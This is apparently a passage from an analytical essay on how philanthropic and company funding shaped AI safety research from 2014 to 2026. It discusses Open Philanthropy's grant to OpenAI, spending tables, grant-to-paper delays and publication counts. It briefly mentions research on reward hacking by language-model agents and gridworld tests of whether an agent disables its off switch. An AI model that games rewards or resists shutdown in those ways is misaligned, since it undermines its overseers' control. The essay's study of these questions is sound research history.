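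These worlds are much simpler than any real task, but researchers still use them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave language models a text version of the grids and a list of moves, without explaining the goals, rewards or dangers.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

DeepMind and Google didn't need charitable funding, but OpenAI relied on donations. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered much more. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year, as general support that OpenAI could spend on any of its work. This was more than three times what Open Philanthropy had by then awarded to MIRI, FHI, FLI and CHAI together. The annual amount was almost as much as Farquhar expected the entire field to spend on AI safety in 2017.

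Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence. Its staff believed a few organisations in industry would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the clearest candidates. They hoped close involvement with one of them would lead to more safety research there, make the subject more respectable elsewhere and give safety researchers better careers. They also found it hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought a relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in more situations than any single line of research. OpenAI's other donors made the sum easier to justify, because Open Philanthropy didn't like to provide too much of any organisation's budget.

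The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for promising alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems. The grant page does not require OpenAI to employ a set number of safety researchers or spend a minimum amount on them. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per researcher, $10 million a year would have paid for 33, compared with the one and a half he thought OpenAI had. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so most of the grant probably supported that.

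Open Philanthropy's grant was a large sum for OpenAI too. OpenAI's expenses in 2016 were $11,237,676, according to Siviq, a website that publishes figures from charities' tax returns. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of a little over $30 million. Open Philanthropy's yearly payment would have covered almost a third of that.

Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant page, and also consulted other safety organisations and laboratories. But it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most important laboratories. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, so their advice wasn't independent, though it may well have been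 right.

### The criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism came within weeks, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Ben Hoffman, 2017). Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research could lead to superintelligence, a second strong laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind to hurry, and publishing the results would help less careful groups catch up. If it could not, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. Hoffman thought the second case more likely, and said the diverted resources included Karnofsky's time as well as the $30 million.

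Several people disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google Brain also did advanced research and were all older than OpenAI, so it made little sense to describe a race between two laboratories. Hoffman conceded that this was plausible. Andrew Schreiber argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, particularly in Asia. Another commenter thought that researchers would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that was also good at building AI.

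Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping a breakthrough secret might be safer. By the time of the grant, its staff believed OpenAI had moved closer to their view. Commenters on Hoffman's post noted that two senior OpenAI staff members had said they would not release dangerous work.

I think Hoffman's point about time was the strongest. Karnofsky had said a year earlier that Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff time than of money, and he now planned to spend part of every week at one grantee. The claim that OpenAI would draw people away from safety looks weaker, at least at first, since Christiano published the preferences paper there only three months after the grant. Whether OpenAI sped up a dangerous race is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe what DeepMind would have done without it. In a later interview,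 Karnofsky said the grant was partly a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

### A charity that hired like a company

Farquhar classed OpenAI's safety team as industry, alongside DeepMind's and Google Brain's, which is reasonable because it did similar work and competed with them for the same researchers. But in 2016 OpenAI had no product to sell and, like MIRI, depended on rich supporters, though on a much larger scale. That year it applied to the IRS for recognition as a charity, saying it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its assets then included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

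Counting OpenAI's $450,000 as charity spending instead of company spending would change Farquhar's totals only slightly, cutting the companies' share of 2016 spending from 24% to 18%. The classification matters more for individual papers. Company money paid for DeepMind's part of the preferences paper, while donations to OpenAI paid for Christiano's and Amodei's part. Musk helped found OpenAI and paid for most of the FLI round, so his money may have supported Christiano both at Berkeley and at OpenAI.

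Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant could have paid some of those salaries from March 2017. Christiano had joined before the grant, and the experiments were probably well under way by then. Because the grant was for general support and was combined with other donations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it paid for safety research.

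## Did neural-network safety work follow the money?

Single grants like the one to OpenAI are hard to trace to particular experiments. The funding cases as a group still allow a rough test of the small-budget explanation, because it has implications for when neural-network safety work should have started and who should have done it.

### What each explanation predicts

If a lack of money was what held back neural-network experiments, they should have started soon after the funding arrived, allowing time to hire people and write papers. They should have started mainly at the organisations that received the money, while similar groups without it carried on as before. Records from before the funding should also show plans that lacked money, such as rejected proposals for experiments or fundraising appeals for computers and machine learning engineers.

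If the main limit on neural-network safety work was how researchers framed the problem, the extra money at MIRI and FHI should have paid for more mathematics and strategy. Neural-network safety work should have started among people who expected advanced AI to resemble the networks they were already training, whether or not a safety funder supported them. Records from the years with less funding should contain few plans for experiments, because the people writing them would not have wanted to run any.

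A shortage of qualified people would look a lot like framing from the outside, since in both cases the work appears at laboratories that already employ deep learning specialists. The difference is whether the poorer organisations advertised for machine learning researchers and failed to find them, as they would in a shortage, or didn't advertise because they had a different outlook.

A rise in neural-network safety work is consistent with all of these accounts, so when and where the work increased is more useful for telling them apart than the total.

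### How much of the spending went to neural networks

Farquhar sorted the projects behind his yearly totals into subfields. He labeled four projects as technical work on deep reinforcement learning: the safety teams at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, and CHAI at Berkeley. None of the four spent anything on this work in 2014.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety spending ($m) | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
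| Labelled deep reinforcement learning ($m) | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Share of all spending | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Laboratories' part of the labelled sum | 100% | 97% | 81% |

On these figures, neural-network safety work went from nothing to a fifth of the field's spending in one year, then grew at about the same pace as the rest of the field. The three laboratories account for nearly all of that spending. Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy had given any of them a grant by the end of 2016.

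Farquhar's separate entries add up to his published totals for 2015 and 2016, apart from rounding. His 2017 entries add up to about $10.1 million, roughly $400,000 less than his published total, and using the lower figure would raise that year's share to 26%. Without the Center for Applied Rationality, the 2017 entries come to about $9.1 million, close to McAleese's total.

The labels need more correction. CHAI's entry describes its programme as inverse reinforcement learning, and its 2016 and 2017 papers used small grids and linear rewards. The three FLI projects that proposed to train or test neural networks are labelled as something else. The laboratory figures for 2016 are probably about double the real cost, because most of the researchers started partway through the year. Laurent Orseau, DeepMind's only safety researcher for most of that year, was proving theorems about off switches.

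| Estimate for 2016 | $m | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's label | 1.65 | 25% |
| Without CHAI, with the three FLI projects | 1.70 | 26% |
| Also halving the laboratories' costs | 0.90 | 16% |
| Also leaving out Orseau | 0.60 | 10% |

Even the lowest figure is generous, since it includes the time that Amodei, Olah and Christiano spent writing *Concrete Problems*. The same exclusions leave almost nothing for 2015. Orseau accounts for DeepMind's $400,000, and OpenAI existed for only a few weeks that year. That leaves Farquhar's guess of $150,000 for half a person at Google Brain, or 5% of the year's total.

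Safety funders paid for a very small part of the neural-network safety work. The three FLI projects spent about $100,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy had supplied about a sixth of the money for FLI's round, so if it paid the same fraction of every project, its share was roughly $17,000. Open Philanthropy's grants did not cause the growth in this work in 2015 and 2016.

### Theorists who moved to DeepMind

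The small-budget explanation could be right about the laboratories even though the grants had little to do with them, because company funding also counts. The best evidence is that several people changed their type of research when they changed employer.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike and others, described a class of ideal reasoners, each of which considers the others possible. Leike did this work at the Australian National University, but the pseudonymous writer Larks gave MIRI some of the credit in *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, a review of 2016 research. After a workshop sponsored by MIRI, Tom Everitt, from the same university, co-wrote a paper formalising the argument that a rational agent wouldn't want to change its own goals. By the end of 2017, Leike, Everitt and Laurent Orseau had all helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds* at DeepMind,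 and Leike had also worked on learning from human preferences.

These researchers had theoretical interests very close to MIRI's, and within about a year and a half they were training neural networks. Something about DeepMind made the difference, probably its working code, colleagues who trained networks every day, and an audience that expected experiments. The cost of the experiments is unlikely to explain the change, because a university department could have paid for them. A small institute that wanted people who trained networks could have gained some of DeepMind's advantages by hiring two or three of them, so money isn't irrelevant.

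The moves are also evidence against a simple version of the framing explanation, which holds that people who think about ideal agents have no use for experiments. The gridworlds tested whether an agent would disable its off switch or drink something that changed its behaviour, and both questions came from the older theory.

### From award to paper

Neural-network safety work can't follow a grant immediately, so the test depends on how long a delay is reasonable.

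| Recipient | Award | Neural-network safety work | Time from first award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuxin Li, Oregon State | July 2015 | Detecting altered images, 2016 | About a year |
| Owain Evans, FHI | July 2015 | Atari experiments, July 2017 | Two years |
| MIRI | August 2016, October 2017 | None published | |
| CHAI | August 2016 | Video games and altered images, late 2018; *Adversarial Policies*, May 2019 | 28 to 33 months |
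| OpenAI | March 2017 | Learning from preferences, June 2017 | Three months |
| FHI, general grants | March 2017, July 2018 | None traced to these grants | |
| Percy Liang's group, Stanford | July 2017 | Certified defences, late 2017; a tighter version in 2018 | Four months, then over a year |

The shortest gaps between grant and paper are the weakest evidence that the money mattered. A project like the preferences paper takes more than three months to plan, run and write up, and Liang's group was already working on guarantees against attackers when its grant began. CHAI's gap of more than two years is about what one would expect of a new centre that first has to recruit and train doctoral students. For a professor who already has students and code, one to two years seems reasonable.

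On those assumptions, the awards of 2015 to 2017 should have produced most of their papers between 2017 and 2020. Yet the laboratories' main experiments appeared in 2017, before most of the grant money could have produced anything. Open Philanthropy's awards for technical AI safety rose about 36-fold, from about $1.2 million in 2015 to about $43 million in 2017, $30 million of which went to OpenAI. Farquhar's spending figures roughly tripled over the same period, but his 2017 figure was a forecast made before Open Philanthropy's largest awards.

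The organizations that received funding also don't match well with those that did neural-network safety work. MIRI and FHI received large grants from Open Philanthropy, but no published neural-network experiment can be traced to them. DeepMind received nothing from either funder but became one of the main sources of such work.

Work on certified defences offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Kolter and Wong kept pace with Liang's group without an FLI award or one of Open Philanthropy's three large grants to professors. One pair of papers can't prove much, but if the grants had been essential, Kolter and Wong should have been well behind.

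### Looking for blocked projects

If money was the obstacle, some researchers should have had experiments planned that they could not fund. The best place to look for them is FLI's 2015 competition, which was open to anyone with a nonprofit to administer the grant. About 300 people applied and 37 won. Of the 34 winning projects with a published description, three proposed to train or test neural networks for a safety question. If the same proportion held among the 263 or so unsuccessful applicants, about 23 neural-network safety projects went unfunded. At the round's average research award, they would have cost roughly $3.4 million.

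That would be many blocked projects, more than the whole field produced in 2016, and it is the best argument for the small-budget explanation. The true figure could be higher, because Open Philanthropy suspected that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. It could also be much lower, because the failed proposals were presumably weaker on average and professors with other grants may have done the work anyway. FLI has kept the unsuccessful proposals confidential, so nobody can check the guess against an actual count.

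The records of the two older institutes are less ambiguous. MIRI's appeals to donors sought money to hire more researchers for its mathematical agenda, and it began advertising for engineers with machine learning experience only in 2017. FHI took what academic grants it could get and would have preferred to do more strategy and philosophy. A poor institute may not bother to write down plans it can't afford, so the absence of such plans is only moderate evidence. But MIRI did write down plans for 13 to 17 researchers when it had seven.

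Hiring was also much harder to afford in the early years. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 for a company researcher, a single deep learning specialist would have taken 32% of everything MIRI spent in 2014, 17% in 2016 and 8% in 2018. Cost alone could have kept MIRI from hiring one in 2014, but not in 2018, when MIRI still said that deep networks weren't its main interest.

### Counting papers

Spending figures don't measure research output, so it would help to know how many safety papers appeared each year and how many involved neural networks. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) is the most careful attempt at such a count for this period. It collects research on the safety of transformative AI and aims for near-complete coverage of formal papers from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 in all. It separates technical research from work on strategy,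 forecasting and policy.

Riedel and Deibel's database contains 92 technical papers from 2019, 73 of them from the 17 organisations, and 82 from 2020, 50 of them from the organisations. They considered the pandemic, a move towards blog posts and delays in finding recent papers as possible causes of the fall, but couldn't explain it, and they warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. When blog posts and other web content are included, the total rises from 125 items in 2019 to 161 in 2020, which makes a real decline in research less likely.

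They named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. Three of those four had large grants from Open Philanthropy, which fits the small-budget explanation. MIRI's absence fits too, though oddly, because by then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

The counting method ties these totals to funding, however. Riedel and Deibel credited a paper to an organisation if an author worked there or if the paper acknowledged its funding, and they searched most thoroughly for papers from the organisations. A new organisation would therefore raise the count even if its staff had already been writing similar papers elsewhere.

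The database also selects papers by motive. It leaves out papers that would probably have been written without any concern about transformative AI, which excludes most research on altered images. Decision theory for AGI generally qualifies. In the comments on the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, one of the compilers called Dan Hendrycks's papers "very borderline". The compiler had added them, along with papers by Wong and Cohen, but expected a later review to drop them as too concerned with near-term problems. Hendrycks held one of Open Philanthropy's fellowships. By this standard, some of the neural-network work that safety funders paid for doesn't count as safety work, and the count is biased towards the theoretical research that existed before the funding.

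A broader count covers every paper accepted from 2019 onwards at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety papers in every 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15 |
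| 2024 | 370 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 61 |
| 2026 | 999 | 83 |

The conference count has only nine papers for 2019, compared with 92 technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database. Their database includes preprints, journal articles and papers from smaller conferences, and the language model used its own criteria for what to count. Few of the papers in the conference count are pure theory. Only 27 of the 2,328 concern agent foundations, compared with 657 on interpretability and 298 on robustness to attack.

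The conference count starts too late to compare the years before and after the first grants, but it shows that those grants had not produced a wave of conference papers by 2020 or 2021, when most of their results should have appeared. The steep rise came in 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models the centre of the field. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory also found fast growth in safety publications worldwide, with an especially large jump in 2023, although safety remained a very small part of AI research.

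Open Philanthropy's April 2022 grants for deep learning work would also fit a rise in 2023 and 2024, given a lag of one to two years. But the 24 recipients are unlikely to have written more than a small part of the additional papers, since the number of accepted safety papers grew by 269 between 2023 and 2024, or about 11 per recipient.

Of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text, 120 (about 5%) credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, and no more than ten credit any other single philanthropic funder. About a quarter of the papers have a verifiable link to any safety organisation or funder, and that proportion fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search covered only a fixed list of organisations and the first part of each acknowledgement, so the true proportions are higher. Even so, researchers outside the safety organisations account for most of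 the growth.

The early money could still have contributed to the later growth, but with a longer delay. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical safety groups with their founding dates and finds slow growth until 2020 and fast growth afterwards. Only three of the groups date from 2017 to 2019, compared with more than 20 from 2021 and 2022. Several of the later founders had been at places that Open Philanthropy funded. Hadfield-Menell, from CHAI, started a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Christiano left OpenAI to start the Alignment Research Center, and Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety. If grants helped mainly by training people, the lag was about five years rather than two.

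Some of the list's dates for groups are clearly wrong. For example, it gives 2016 for Jacob Steinhardt's research group, when he was still a doctoral student. One reader also objected that the list counts people employed at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups and misses academics who do the work under another name.

### Did the money follow the interest?

Deep learning's successes could have caused both the grants and the research. By 2015 neural networks were winning image contests and learning to play Atari games, which made it easier to believe that very capable AI might be built this way. That belief gave machine learning researchers a reason to study how networks fail and rich donors a reason to fund them.

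The order of events gives some support to the view that interest in safety came before the money. Orseau was at DeepMind before FLI's grantees had spent anything. Musk decided to give after seeing research leaders from the big companies among the signatories of FLI's letter. In 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt told Karnofsky what machine learning research was missing.

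*Concrete Problems* also seems to have found an audience that didn't depend on safety grants. About 95 papers in 2017 addressed one or more of its problems, at least loosely, while Farquhar's entire list of AI safety projects for that year had fewer than 50 entries. Some of the 95 would have appeared anyway under a different heading, because imitation learning and robustness were already active research areas.

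Early donors don't appear to have been chasing deep learning's success, since only 3.6% of FLI's round went to neural-network projects. Farquhar, in the article on AI Impacts, dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about ideal agents and contains very little about training networks. The early donors seem to have responded to an argument about the distant future, while the people at DeepMind and OpenAI were responding to existing systems. The two kinds of interest could have grown separately, though they probably encouraged each other.

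Timing can't show whether funding caused a rise in neural-network safety work in 2017, because there were other possible causes. *Timeline of AI safety* lists four developments in 2016: Open Philanthropy's decision to focus on AI safety, *Concrete Problems*, the growth of OpenAI's safety work and the launch of CHAI. Any of them could have caused the rise, and Amodei and Christiano were involved in more than one.

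### Short of money or short of people?

People in AI safety disagreed at the time about what the field lacked, but their statements conflict less when grouped by the kind of work they had in mind.

People who said money was short were mostly talking about theory or small academic projects. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff thought FLI had more good proposals than it could fund. MIRI missed its fundraising target in 2016 while it had candidates to hire. None of the organisations that reviewed a draft of Larks's 2016 comparison said they didn't want more donations. This is weak evidence that they all thought they could use more money, since charities seldom turn it away.

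Most of those who reported a shortage of people were talking about machine learning. Karnofsky complained that few people had both the technical background and the interest. Cotton-Barratt thought research close to mainstream machine learning lacked people more than funds. In February 2017 Farquhar warned that slow hiring at the new university centres could limit spending, and urged the community to "go out of its way" to help CHAI and Bengio's group recruit and keep good staff. He also wanted more heads of research groups to take up the agenda of *Concrete Problems*. By the end of 2017, CHAI wasn't looking for more money.

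Farquhar also warned that many of the grants supporting FLI's projects and FHI would end in 2018, which might leave their staff without funding. The field could then lose people even if it was short of them overall.

Larks made a more general argument against giving more money to the newest organisations. Many already had enough to work for a few years, so a donor could wait and judge the results. If a new group couldn't produce anything with its first large grant, more money probably wouldn't help. Larks allowed one exception, for a group that needs some minimum sum to attract a critical mass of talented people and so would succeed with $6 million but not with $5.9 million. Nothing in CHAI's history suggests such a threshold. It got $5.6 million, hired steadily, and came to neural networks late because of its agenda.

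The shortage of people for neural-network safety work was partly a shortage of money to hire them. Google and DeepMind didn't have MIRI's trouble hiring deep learning specialists, because they paid more and offered better colleagues. With enough money in 2013 to match those terms for ten people, somebody could probably have started an experimental safety group. That would have cost about $3 million a year at Farquhar's rate, nearly twice what the entire field spent in 2014. The shortage of people therefore supports the small-budget explanation if the claim is that the field lacked a budget of that size, but gives it little support if the claim is only that MIRI and FHI needed a bit more.

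Even $3 million might not have attracted specialists in 2013, because they would have been leaving the centre of a fast-moving field for a subject with no senior figures. Karnofsky described this chicken-and-egg problem in 2017. *Concrete Problems* and Russell's reputation probably did more to ease it than salaries could have.

### Money and outlook together

The hardest problem for any test is that the funders chose people partly for their outlook. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than it had considered because its advisers doubted MIRI's approach, and it funded Liang because it was confident he shared its interests. If Liang's group then did more neural-network safety work than MIRI, the difference could come from the money, the outlook or the selection.

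The case for selection is stronger if most of the money went to people who already worked with neural networks. By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $48 million to FLI, MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and the professors at Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley. About 73% of that went to OpenAI and the professors, all of whom already trained networks. But OpenAI received $30 million, most of which probably paid for making AI more capable. Of the remaining money, which was meant specifically for safety, only 29% went to people who already worked with neural networks. Most of it went to places with other interests, so Open Philanthropy wasn't simply funding more of what deep learning laboratories already did.

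Individual donors also influenced which research was funded. Larks rated a paper lower if researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. MIRI's mathematics did very well by that standard because hardly anyone else would have done it. For the same reason, Larks thought MIRI's turn to machine learning was possibly a mistake, but admitted that mainstream researchers had generally not done that work either. A donor who applied this rule would have moved money away from neural networks in the years when few people were studying their safety. The rule is reasonable for a donor who wants each dollar to make a difference, but it assumes that somebody else will do the replaceable work.

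A few cases come close to separating budget from outlook, because one changed much more than the other.

| | Mainly interested in theory or strategy | Already inclined to experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget rose sharply | MIRI, 2017–2020: no published neural-network experiments | Liang's group, from 2017: certified defences and more students |
| Budget stayed about the same | Stuart Armstrong at FHI: theorems | Owain Evans at FHI: Atari experiments |

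MIRI is the most informative of these cases. Much of its extra money in 2017 came from a boom in cryptocurrency prices, unrelated to the merits of studying neural networks. The money wasn't neutral, since donors chose MIRI because they liked its approach, but MIRI didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval for the research it spent the money on. It could have started an experimental deep learning group, but it wrote software in Haskell instead.

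Evans's case is nearly the reverse. His FLI award stayed the same size throughout, and his work moved to neural networks as his collaborators changed. If the pattern in the table is right, researchers with a suitable outlook could run a first experiment with very little money, while those without it ran none even with a large budget. Once the work had begun, more money paid for more of it, as it did for Liang.

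It's easy to reason in a circle here by deciding after the fact that whoever ran experiments must have been inclined to. Looking only at what people wrote before the money came guards against this. MIRI set out its preferences plainly in its 2014 agenda and 2017 reports. In 2015, two years before his larger grant, Liang proposed to study how learning systems fail on unfamiliar data. Evans's 2015 proposal is less clear, since few people would have predicted the Atari experiments from it alone.

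Fewer than half of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows had research interests close to safety when they won their fellowships. This shows that money and skill with neural networks weren't enough to draw students into safety work, and that the subject also had to appeal to them.

By 2021, comparisons of this kind were no longer possible within Open Philanthropy's main programme for technical research. Its call for proposals that year required every applicant to work with deep learning, so a grant that increased a group's budget also determined the type of system it would study.
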